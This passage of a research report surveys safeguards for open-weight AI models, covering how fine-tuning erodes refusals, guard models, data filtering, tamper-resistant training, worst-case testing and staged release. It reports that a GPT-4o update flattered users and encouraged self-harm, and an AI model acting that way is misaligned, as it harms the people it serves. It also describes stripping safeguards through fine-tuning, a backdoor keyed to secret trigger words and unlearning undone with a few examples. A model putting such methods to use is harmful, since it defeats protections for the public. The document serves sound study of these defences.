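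Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested the idea by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca. The original model answered 6% of harmful requests. After training on 100 random examples it answered 76%, and after training on the 100 examples that conflicted least with its refusals it answered 53% or 67%, depending on the ranking method. A version with much more safety training answered more harmful requests after training on the second method's least conflicting examples (71%) than after training on random ones (63%). Screening the data can reduce the loss of refusals but does not reliably prevent it.

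Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, followed the weights during training. They first fine-tuned a copy of the model on harmful data and took the difference between its weights and the original weights, θ₀, as a danger direction *V*. At each step *t* of harmless fine-tuning, they then measured how far the weights had moved in that direction:

*p*(*t*) = (θₜ − θ₀) · *V* / ‖*V*‖.

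During fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly, *p* rose throughout. The safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 as *p* went from 0 to 6, but then dropped below 1 even though *p* was rising more slowly. A model that passes a safety test halfway through fine-tuning may therefore fail the same test at the end.

Wang and colleagues also score the risk of each training example by whether a single training step on it would move the weights more in the danger direction or in an equivalent safety direction. This is consistent with what Guo and colleagues found if examples vary in how much damage they do but ordinary ones still do a lot. The scores reportedly carry over from one model to another, so a company that sells fine-tuning could rank a customer's letters by risk in advance. A clinic is unlikely to do this alone, because it requires first building a deliberately harmful model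 to measure against.

### What changes inside the model

Guo and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned model still detects that a request is harmful but no longer refuses it. They decoded the model's internal state after each of its processing layers to see whether it favoured the opening words of a refusal or of a helpful answer. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusal still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for a helpful answer rose earlier and went higher.

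They also measured how sensitive refusals were to small changes in the weights. For each block of weights they took the gradient *g* of the log-probability of refusing each of *N* harmful requests and computed

*F* = (1/*N*) Σ *gg*ᵀ.

The largest eigenvalue of *F* measures how strongly refusals respond to a small change in the most sensitive direction. After 100 harmless examples, it rose by a factor of 11.2 in the output weights of the last layer, while the equivalent figure for science questions rose by a factor of only 1.2. This may be why refusals degrade so much more than knowledge.

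In a third experiment, they copied the internal state of the original model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the original's preference for refusing, but that figure means little by itself because the state at that point more or less determines the next word. Copying earlier states had less effect, which is more informative because it suggests that much of the change happens in the later layers.

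The best evidence for their account is how easily refusals return. When Guo and colleagues made each answer begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", the share of harmful answers fell from 86% to 35% in one version of the model and from 60% to 2% in another. This changed no weights, so the model must have kept most of what it needed to refuse.

### Compression, merging and unfamiliar uses

People also modify models without training them. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, and merging averages the weights of several derivatives. Tse and colleagues want developers to test safeguards against both, because current safeguards typically fail under at least some modifications. The measure *p* gives a rough idea of what a merge might do. If two derivatives of the same model have drifted by *p*₁ and *p*₂, a merge that takes a share *a* from the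 first has drifted by *ap*₁ + (1 − *a*)*p*₂. Merging a damaged model should therefore dilute the damage only if the other model is intact. This is an inference from the geometry, so anyone who merges models should test the result.

An unmodified model can cause harm too, if people use it for something its developer never tested. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed on 1.6% of the dangerous medical queries overall but on 11.8% of those about illegal organ removal and anaesthesia. Li and colleagues think general safety training mostly teaches a model to reject openly malicious requests, whereas medicine requires finer judgements about doses, context and where to send the patient. A model with a good average score from its developer can therefore still be weak in the area where a clinic works.

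### One flaw in many products

When many products use the same open model, they share its biases and security weaknesses. Tse and colleagues warn that this can lead to correlated failures. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 clinics run chatbots and any given base model has a 1% chance of a serious hidden flaw. If every clinic uses a different model, on average one clinic will have a flawed chatbot. If they all use the same model, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail together.

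A clinic can't act on news of a flaw in a model unless it knows whether its own model was derived from that one. *modelDNA* (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted 2.9 million models in July 2026 and cites a measurement that more than 60% of the models there name no parent. It proposes identifying the parent by comparing small samples of the weights, which works even after some kinds of modification. Flaws can also spread without anyone copying weights, because developers often train one model on another's output. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers rarely disclose this training in any standard way, so users can't tell where a model's refusals or biases originated.

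### Safer settings in fine-tuning tools

The makers of fine-tuning software could prevent much of the loss by choosing better default settings. The most useful default may be LoRA, which trains only a small set of extra weights. Guo and colleagues compared it with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

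| Model and method | Harmful answers before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples | MMLU, before and after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, full | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6 → 28.0 |
| Llama-3.1, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6 → 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5, full | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3 → 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3 → 71.7 |

The most extreme figures come from models that nobody would use. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, at these rather aggressive settings, left Llama with an MMLU score close to the 25 or so expected from guessing. It had lost nearly all its general knowledge, which a clinic would notice. The Llama model fine-tuned with LoRA is more worrying because it still performs well but answers almost half of the harmful requests. The clinic used a similar number of examples, about 5,000 letters.

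*RefusalGuard* (2026) describes a stricter method that protects the internal patterns behind refusals during training. After ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset, Llama-3.1 refused only 61–66% of harmful requests. The new method preserved refusals much better but slightly reduced performance on the fine-tuning task.

Like the refusals they preserve, these settings act in the event phase. They are nearly as passive as an air bag, because the software maker has to cooperate only once and the clinic then only has to leave the settings alone.

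### Adding examples of refusals

Fine-tuning software could also add harmful requests paired with polite refusals to every customer's data, as Qi and colleagues suggested. In their test, training GPT-3.5 on Alpaca raised its harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. With 250 refusal examples added to the training data, the rate was 21.8%. It was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, so extra examples soon stopped helping.

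Guo and colleagues got far better results by adding the refusal examples in a separate round of training afterwards. Ten reduced harmful answers to zero after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 did so after fine-tuning on 5,000. The two studies used different models and graders, so the order of training may not explain the whole difference. It would still be sensible for a clinic to train on refusals last instead of mixing them in. Scores on most knowledge tests held up, but these tests would not show whether a model had also begun to refuse harmless questions.

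This measure also acts in the event phase. If the software adds the examples by default, the clinic does not have to know that there is a problem or remember to add them after every round of fine-tuning. Including ten examples adds almost no burden, so the case for making them a default is strong even if they work less well outside the laboratory.

### Repeating the safety tests

Testing a model after each modification acts in the pre-event phase by keeping a damaged model away from patients. The clinic has to cooperate every time and act on a bad result. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a choice between deploying, blocking and patching the model, often made without full information about how the supplier trained it.

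Tests clearly can detect lost refusals, since that is how researchers discovered the problem. How much a clean result proves depends on the number of questions. If a model gives unsafe answers to a share *r* of such requests, and each answer is independent of the others, the chance that *n* questions reveal no failure is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

A model that fails 1% of the time has only a 4% chance of answering all 330 of Qi and colleagues' questions without a mistake. But they wrote 30 questions for each subject, and a model that fails 5% of the time on one subject has a 21% chance of answering all 30 without a mistake. A clinic therefore needs to test a model on many medical questions, including ordinary ones from patients, because a general test contains few of either.

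The clinic can trust such a test mainly because it trusts its own staff. Qi and colleagues also trained a model to misbehave only when a request contained three secret words. The model gave answers with the most harmful rating to 4.2% of requests without those words, close to the original model's 1.8%, and to 63.3% of requests with them. A retest will catch damage the clinic caused by accident, but it may miss a hidden trigger that someone deliberately added before the clinic downloaded the model.

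### Guard models switched on by default

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025) says that removable filters still help against accidents and unsophisticated actors, a view Tse and colleagues also took later. It describes its ratings of the various methods as best guesses.

Li and colleagues came closest to testing this judgement when they gave four guard models the 1,100 dangerous medical queries, along with 1,000 harmless questions from a medical licensing exam.

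| Guard model | Dangerous queries blocked | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1,085 of 1,100 | 74 of 1,000 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 | 1,063 of 1,100 | 38 of 1,000 |
| ShieldGemma | 1,044 of 1,100 | 53 of 1,000 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 506 of 1,100 | 2 of 1,000 |

The three open guard models blocked between 94.9% and 98.6% of the dangerous queries. Most of those queries are ones a poisoner might send, so the result supports the Institute's view of unsophisticated actors, provided that the guard is still running. It is much weaker evidence about accidents. If a patient honestly asks whether to double a dose of blood thinner, a guard model that screens requests should let the question through. The danger is a wrong answer, which a guard model could catch only by detecting the medical error. For that patient, a rule that sends every dosing question to a nurse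 is the better safeguard.

Blocking can also cause harm, for example when someone who has just taken too many tablets needs to know where to get help. Putting Llama Guard in front of Llama-3.1 reduced unsafe answers from 1.6% to 0.1%, but the score for safe and useful advice fell from 96.2 to 1.3 because the guard stopped the conversation.

A guard model acts in the event phase, and if the hosting software turns it on by default, the clinic's staff only have to leave it on. Whether they do will depend on how often it raises false alarms. Suppose a clinic receives 10,000 questions a year and ten are dangerous. At the rates in the table, Llama Guard would block all or nearly all of the ten, along with about 740 harmless questions. Exam questions are probably more technical than patients' questions, so the actual number of false alarms might be lower. Even so, most of the blocks that staff see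 would be mistakes, and they might soon turn the guard model off, as drivers disabled the starter interlock. OpenAI's service would block only about 20 harmless questions, but it would miss half of the dangerous ones, and a clinic that can't send records to an outside company could not use it.

### Model cards and warnings

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities and limits. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) found 87 instances of developers naming uses their models were not meant for, such as safety-critical systems or use without human supervision. These warnings are meant to prevent harm before it occurs, but they are among the most demanding active measures because they work only if the user reads them, understands them and changes plans.

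Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 75% of the models had some safety information. Many warnings were too vague to act on, such as "may generate harmful content" with no explanation of how the model was tested or when it fails. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones. These figures don't measure how often warnings prevent harm, and the record of seat belt publicity is a reason to expect little from general advice.

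A more specific warning might work better. If the card included a warning that fine-tuning weakens refusals, ten examples for repairing them and a test to run afterwards, a careful member of the clinic's staff could make the repair and run the test in an afternoon. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card recording which models a new one descends from, how its developers trained it to be safe and how it behaved in tests.

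### Licence terms that disappear along the way

Some developers go further and forbid certain uses in the licence or in a separate use policy. Only 21% of the 500 models had a use policy, while 61% came under permissive open-source licences, which generally don't allow restrictions on use. Chae and colleagues doubt that many use policies would hold up in court, since American judges have been sceptical of terms that a user merely had the chance to click on. Use policies can still help prevent accidents, because a clinic that learns it may not use a model for medical advice will probably comply without a lawsuit, although a fraud gang would ignore even a perfectly drafted licence. But the clinic needs to be able to see the restriction on the copy it downloads.

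Often it is not. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, traced 133,812 models that descend from 1,916 originals with ethical restrictions on their use. At each step, whoever publishes a derivative has to restate the restriction, and many people don't. The share of derivatives that still show it halves every 1.31 steps, so after *h* steps it is roughly

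2^(−*h*/1.31),

or 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether anyone could work out from public information which restrictions applied. This was impossible for at least 80% of derivatives more than about seven steps from the original model. Even among direct derivatives, only 38% had clear enough information. More restrictions are lost when people build the models into applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) found that 0.4% of software projects kept the terms of a licence that restricts use, while *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that 4.2% did. Both figures are very low, and the tenfold difference between them probably reflects how the two studies matched models to applications.

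Open-source software loses its licence terms less steadily than open models do. Xu and colleagues followed restrictive licences through Python packages and found some early weakening but no comparably sharp loss. Software packages list their dependencies in machine-readable form, whereas a fine-tuned model inherits its parent's abilities through its weights but keeps its parent's licence terms only if someone copies them.

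A website that distributes models could change this when people upload them. Xu and colleagues compared two rules. The first makes a derivative automatically inherit its parent's terms, which helps only with near-perfect enforcement and does nothing for models whose ancestors never stated any terms. The second requires everyone who publishes a model to declare its terms, which helps even with moderate enforcement. Under the second rule, publishers would have to take one action per upload, which most have no reason to refuse, and the clinic would at least find the warning on the copy it downloads.

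## Safeguards against deliberate misuse of open models

A warning on a download page can help a clinic, but a fraud gang will ignore it. To work against people who intend harm, a safeguard has to leave the model unable to do what they want, or make the missing ability difficult to restore. The developer has to do nearly all of this work before publishing the weights.

### Documented misuse

The clearest evidence of misuse concerns synthetic images of child sexual abuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making them. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that searches for such material, found 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025 (*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse*, 2026), 14% more than in 2024 (*‘Dangerous’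 AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, and analysts placed 65% of the videos in the most extreme category. Open-source video models became much more widely available that year, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*.

If the total includes every video, the number of still images must have fallen by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. Offenders may have moved to video. But IWF warns that the counts also depend on where analysts look and what the public reports, so they are a poor guide to how much material exists.

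People have also published thousands of open text models that they fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and researchers have found others made for malicious tasks. Nobody knows how many people who download these models go on to commit a crime.

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers take software that security testers built to probe defences and run it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the most prominent of these testing tools. The NCSC did not say how many attacks used open models, so their contribution is unclear.

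The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness behind the attacks, and it thinks the tools give a typical attacker no new capability. The tools do make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Developers are limited in what they can do about this, because the abilities that help attackers are mostly ordinary programming and persistence, which paying customers also want.

### Four types of actor and the derivatives they share

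Tse and colleagues group the people who might exploit an open model by capability. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how far refusals alone would hold back each group.

| Actor | Means | Effect of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Standard software and bypass tools that others have made | Some, until they find a derivative without refusals |
| Skilled developers | One powerful machine and public fine-tuning tools | Little, if the model fits on the machine |
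| Professional teams | Engineers who can modify a whole model and build agents around it | Very little |
| Well-resourced actors | Expertise, data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's | Almost none |

A closed service can choose which of these people to admit, but an open release reaches all of them at once. These people can also help each other. Once a professional team removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result, downloading that version is the easiest way for ordinary users to get a model without safeguards. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to treat a capability as dangerous at a lower level in an open model than in a closed one.

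A derivative doesn't give an ordinary user all the resources of the team that made it. Someone who downloads a modified copy of a model with three trillion parameters still has to rent servers to run it, and someone with hostile plans in biology still needs a laboratory. It also matters whether the people who can remove a safeguard want to share the result. An intelligence service has good reason to keep its version private, whereas a hobbyist who dislikes refusals will readily publish one. The thousands of published models without safeguards show that there are many such hobbyists. Fewer people may be willing to build and publish a model trained on weapons research, though nobody has measured this.

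IWF's *Charity urges for 'zero tolerance' of 'dangerous' AI child sexual abuse* calls for an EU ban on models fine-tuned to generate abuse imagery and on the imagery itself. Banning the models would let authorities act against anyone who publishes one without first linking the model to a particular image.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can filter hazardous material out of the training data before training starts, so that a derivative of the model with its refusals removed still lacks the hazardous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) carried out the most thorough public test of this method in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They trained some on all the text and others on a filtered version without biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

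The filter worked in two steps. A program first searched every document for words on a list, such as "pathogen". About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of these words and went straight into the training data. A small language model then classified the rest as hazardous or not. The process used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training and took about a day and a half on 80 chips.

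O'Brien and colleagues also tried a version that skipped the second step and discarded every document the word search flagged. This removed 8.4% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.4% from a shorter final phase, including many that were harmless.

To measure what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is close to hazardous but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original questions, compared with 25% for guessing, so the researchers used two overlapping subsets. The first kept the 868 questions that other models couldn't guess from the answers alone. The second had 1,076 questions, and the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. On the second subset, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Their general knowledge, common sense and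 reading comprehension showed no noticeable decline.

They then retrained the filtered models on text about the missing subjects. The models resisted relearning them for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore any of the knowledge. Filtering would therefore survive the clinic's fine-tuning, unlike the model's refusals.

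### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Fine-tuning a model for ten thousand steps costs little because computing power is cheap. Casper and colleagues warn that retraining a model for thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The longest runs by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour per chip. Anyone able to fine-tune for 100 steps can almost certainly afford a few thousand more.

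Getting hazardous text to train on may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker. The full set of WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, even though it is only a fairly harmless stand-in for such text. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find experts, but they concede that nobody knows how much hazardous text the attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

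If they are right, filtering makes data the obstacle to misuse instead of computing power, and data is a much larger obstacle. Ordinary users and most skilled developers could not get enough of it, but well-resourced actors could, since Tse and colleagues define them partly by the data they own. Copying is a problem here too, because once one person assembles the text, retrains a model and publishes it, others can use that model without repeating the work.

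IWF notes that people can fine-tune image generators on photographs of real abuse. Some offenders may already have such photographs, and so have the kind of training data that the developer removed. Filtering can keep abuse imagery out of the original model, but it gives weaker protection against these offenders than against someone who would have to compile a library of weapons research.

### Knowledge, behaviour and text supplied by the user

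A filtered model can still use hazardous information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was included. An open model connected to a search engine could find such text itself.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right paper could simply read it, so the model adds little. They underrate how hard it is to find the right paper. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and that the same may be true of models. If so, filtering would still make a model less useful for weapons research. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

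Filtering also works much better on specialised facts than on general behaviour. Two groups removed toxic and other harmful text from training data and found that their models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer can remove most of the documents containing a precise scientific fact because there are few of them, whereas being abusive or going along with a harmful request requires no particular fact. They add that a model may even need some examples of bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. This explanation fits the existing results, but nobody has tested it directly.

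Filtering is poorly suited to stopping the fraud gang, because its messages resemble ordinary business letters. Hacking is an intermediate case, because the same knowledge of software flaws serves both attackers and the people who repair them. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate the two uses. In some studies, filtering also failed to remove knowledge of narrow scientific topics, as opposed to whole fields.

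Filtering may also work less well on larger models. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and could not hold a conversation, and even the unfiltered one scored only just above 50% on the original WMDP-Bio test. A much larger model might learn more from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses. It might also work out some of the missing knowledge by reasoning, as the American developer Thinking Machines acknowledges in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*.

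Data filtering had less encouraging results for gpt-oss, the open model OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI had filtered the training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, and found that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

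The two results can be reconciled. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything their filter flagged, whereas halving a dataset may still leave several documents containing the same fact. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of a filter matter a great deal, and complain that developers rarely publish them. A developer's statement that it filtered its training data is therefore little evidence of safety unless the developer also shows what knowledge the finished model lacks.

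O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology in place of accurate biology. This brought no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous topics. They suspect that the false documents still taught the models enough vocabulary to guess well.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Most developers decide how to protect a model after they have trained it, when it is too late to filter the training data. Tamper-resistant training is designed to change the finished weights so that later fine-tuning cannot easily restore a harmful ability. Some methods, known as unlearning, are designed to remove the model's knowledge of a subject. Others simulate attacks during training and adjust the weights to withstand them.

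Inventors often report that these methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best methods have lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. Part of this gap may come from the difference in units, since each step usually includes several examples. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps would cover 4,800 examples. The difference in units probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because O'Brien and colleagues put the limit of the best earlier methods at dozens or hundreds of examples.

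The methods that last longest tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning mostly hides knowledge without removing it, and that outsiders have undone leading methods with as few as ten unrelated examples. A clinic that fine-tuned the model for its own work could therefore undo the safeguard by accident.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with Circuit Breaking, one of the strongest of these methods, which scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous text.

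| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit Breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Model knows little | Model reveals little |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Still knows little | Fails quickly |
| Long retraining on the missing subject | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Fails more than ten times sooner |
| Hazardous text supplied with the question | Answers well | Struggles to use the text |
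| Retraining and supplied text together | Fails | Fails |

The methods have different weaknesses, so a model with both did better across the full set of tests than a model with only one. No combination withstood the last test. Circuit Breaking mainly adds protection against ordinary users, who run a model unmodified and paste in a document, but a professional team could get past it.

The results for filtering deserve some of the same caution, because the people who built the filtered models also ran the attacks on them. They used more retraining than any earlier study they could find, and they published the models so that others could try. But developers' own estimates in this field have a poor record, and the figure of 10,000 steps should be treated as provisional until outsiders have seriously tried to break the models.

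Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard in a model's weights, so the realistic aim is to make removing safeguards burdensome. One newer approach confines a dangerous ability to a separate part of the model during training, which the developer leaves out of the release. So far this approach has worked only in small models.

### Testing the worst case before release

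Developers usually test the model they are about to publish, but someone who wants to misuse it can modify it. Developers therefore need to know what the model could do after the most capable likely attacker had modified it. In worst-case testing, the developer tries to find this out by modifying the model as that attacker would. This lets the developer find out before publication whether releasing the model would be a mistake, but it doesn't make the model safer.

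Wallace and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker who had real expertise, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Their modified version almost never refused a request and kept its general abilities, so refusals would not have slowed such an attacker much.

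They tested whether the modified model reached the level OpenAI calls High, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known biological threat. They compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged below that level. On OpenAI's biology tests, the modified model scored one point higher than o3 on one measure and lower on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a leading Chinese open model.

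In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped. Neither the modified model nor o3 could complete any attack on a simulated network without hints. The modified model would have needed an estimated 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them, and that many attempts against a live system would probably expose the attacker. Most of its failures came from weak general skills, such as poor use of time and tools, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge.

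OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and agreed that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field. OpenAI then published the weights.

This is a much better basis for a decision than a count of refusals, but it can only show that the worst case is at least as bad as what the testers achieved. Wallace and colleagues had small training sets and fairly simple tools, and they did not try adding back the biology documents that had been filtered out. The results also go out of date, because the gpt-oss weights will still be available when people know much more about getting the most capability out of a model. The simple hacking agents of August 2025 already look old. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, which makes SecureBio's outside tests more valuable.

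Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Thinking Machines has since done so for Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small. It fine-tuned versions of both that complied with harmful requests, and found that these versions gave no help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons beyond what existing open models already gave.

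Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for signs that the model might escape human control. None found that it added meaningfully to the risk from open models already available.

Thinking Machines reports conclusions without scores, and its worst case appears to be milder than OpenAI's. It describes training the models to comply, whereas Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI also trained theirs to be better at the dangerous tasks. Inkling's test is therefore more informative about a skilled developer who removes refusals than about a well-resourced actor who adds new abilities. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous abilities between models with and without safeguards widens with model size, so this distinction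 will matter more as models grow.

### Marginal risk

Both companies justified their releases partly by marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The argument is that if a misuser can download an equally good model elsewhere, withholding a model protects nobody and deprives clinics and researchers of a useful tool.

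The objection is that small increases add up. If *R*ᵢ is the total risk after the *i*th release, the marginal risk of that release is *R*ᵢ − *R*ᵢ₋₁. Over *n* releases these differences sum to

(*R*₁ − *R*₀) + (*R*₂ − *R*₁) + … + (*R*ₙ − *R*ₙ₋₁) = *R*ₙ − *R*₀,

which can be as large as you like even when every term is small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk from open models stands at 20, that society can cope with 50, and that each release adds 3. The tenth release brings the total to 50 and the eleventh takes it past the limit. The eleventh developer can say, truthfully, that its model adds no more than any of the others did.

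Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and recommend looking at absolute as well as marginal risk. Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time. Their rule is still partly relative, since under it a model well below the closed frontier needs only light precautions. Because the frontier advances, a rule based only on the gap could allow a release that would have seemed reckless months earlier. In October, GLM-5.3 was well behind the frontier but had almost caught up with the closed models that alarmed security agencies in April.

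An open release can add risk even when its abilities only match those of a closed model, if the closed model's developer keeps logs and bans customers who misuse it. Thinking Machines compared Inkling with other open models, which is a fairer test of misuse risk than a comparison with closed models.

The marginal argument is sound for a single developer who cannot influence the others, but as a rule for all developers it sets no limit on how dangerous the abilities of released models can become. A fixed limit would work only if nearly every developer capable of reaching it complied, because one holdout is enough to provide an easy route to misuse.

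### Staged release

A developer that isn't sure whether to publish a model's weights can widen access gradually. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3, citing the risk that people would use its abilities for harm as well as good. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then broadened access, including through a programming interface, and published the weights only when the safety evaluations and other preparations were complete. This account comes from a framework by Tse and colleagues that Z.AI co-wrote. It doesn't report what the partners found or whether Z.AI changed anything as a result, so it shows that a leading open developer can stage a release but not that staging reduced any harm.

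Thinking Machines explains what each stage is for. Early access lets defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. Anthropic took this approach when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of trusted organisations. Fine-tuning on the developer's own servers lets customers adapt a model while the developer can still watch for abuse and cut off access. This is riskier than ordinary access but less risky than publishing the weights. A period of monitored public use then gives the developer some idea of the misuse to expect.

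Staged release gives defenders time, which helps more against some harms than others. A software company that fixes a flaw during the early stage protects every customer who installs the update, but giving a few organisations a model two months early does not make bank customers harder to deceive. A patient misuser can also behave well while the developer is watching and wait until the weights are released to misuse the model. The stages can't last long, because defenders need the lessons from one model before the next arrives.

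Early access also creates a risk if it includes the weights, since any recipient might leak them. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping part of the model on their own servers, although this slows the model down and a determined user may reconstruct the missing part. Encrypted models would be more secure, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than any leading model has.

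### Withholding the weights

Thinking Machines does not assume that its stages must end in publication. Tse and colleagues go further and recommend suspending a release when a model crosses certain red lines, such as those for biological weapons or cyberattacks. Publication is permanent, so it makes sense to wait when the evidence is poor. Defences may improve in the meantime, and a model that is too dangerous to publish this year may be acceptable later.

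Withholding the weights is the only safeguard here that covers general behaviour as well as specialised knowledge. The developer can watch for the fraud gang's messages and close its account, even though no filter could have removed the model's ability to write them. Withholding also helps with accidents. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, learned from outside evaluations that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and restored the old one. It could not do the same for its open model gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

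Keeping the weights private mainly hurts people with honest reasons to want them. A clinic that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company would have to use an older or weaker model, or none. Misusers would lose less than the developer might hope, since the attackers the NCSC described were also buying illegal access to closed models. Their loss also depends on whether other developers have published an equally good model. If the model is well ahead of every open rival, withholding its weights could keep a dangerous ability from nearly everyone who can't build it themselves. At the past year's pace, open models would catch up after some months.

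## Limiting damage after release, whatever the cause

After a developer publishes a model's weights, limiting the damage falls mostly to the companies that host the model, the clinics that run it, and the banks and hospitals that deal with the results. They can correct faulty copies, trace a copy or a piece of text back to a model, or reduce the damage directly by patching software or treating the injured. Correcting a copy works only if the people running it want the correction. Tracing and direct action can help against both accidents and misuse, though not equally.

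### Correcting copies that people already have

OpenAI could roll back its faulty GPT-4o update, but it cannot recall gpt-oss. Open-weight models come with "no undo button", as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel put it in *Beyond the Binary* (2025).

A developer or a website can still stop offering a flawed version. The UK AI Security Institute expects this to slow the model's spread, and suggests publishing a safer replacement so that people stop using the old version sooner. Nobody seems to have measured how well either step works. If the replacement is also more capable, it can attract even people who don't care about safety. A fraud gang, for example, might well switch to a model that writes better Dutch. But the gang would then try to remove the new model's safeguards, so the switch would reduce misuse only if those safeguards were harder to remove than the old ones.

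Developers can also send notices to the people who run the model. The share of accidental harm that a correction prevents is roughly

*r* × *a* × *e*,

where *r* is the share of affected operators whom the notice reaches, *a* is the share of those who install the correction, and *e* is how well it works. Since most models on Hugging Face name no parent, a developer who relied on declared parentage might reach only 40% of operators. If 70% of them installed a correction that removed 90% of the harm (both invented figures), it would prevent about 25% of the total. Doubling the reach would double the benefit. For the gang, *a* is zero and no improvement in reach would help.

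Even willing operators may be slow to install a corrected version. A clinic that fine-tuned the old version has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new one and test the result. A hosting company can be faster because it can replace the model on its own servers for all its customers.

Some notices also help attackers. If a developer announces that a certain hidden instruction makes the model leak files, attackers learn how to exploit every uncorrected copy. A warning about bad dosing advice is much less useful to them.

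### Finding out which model a copy came from

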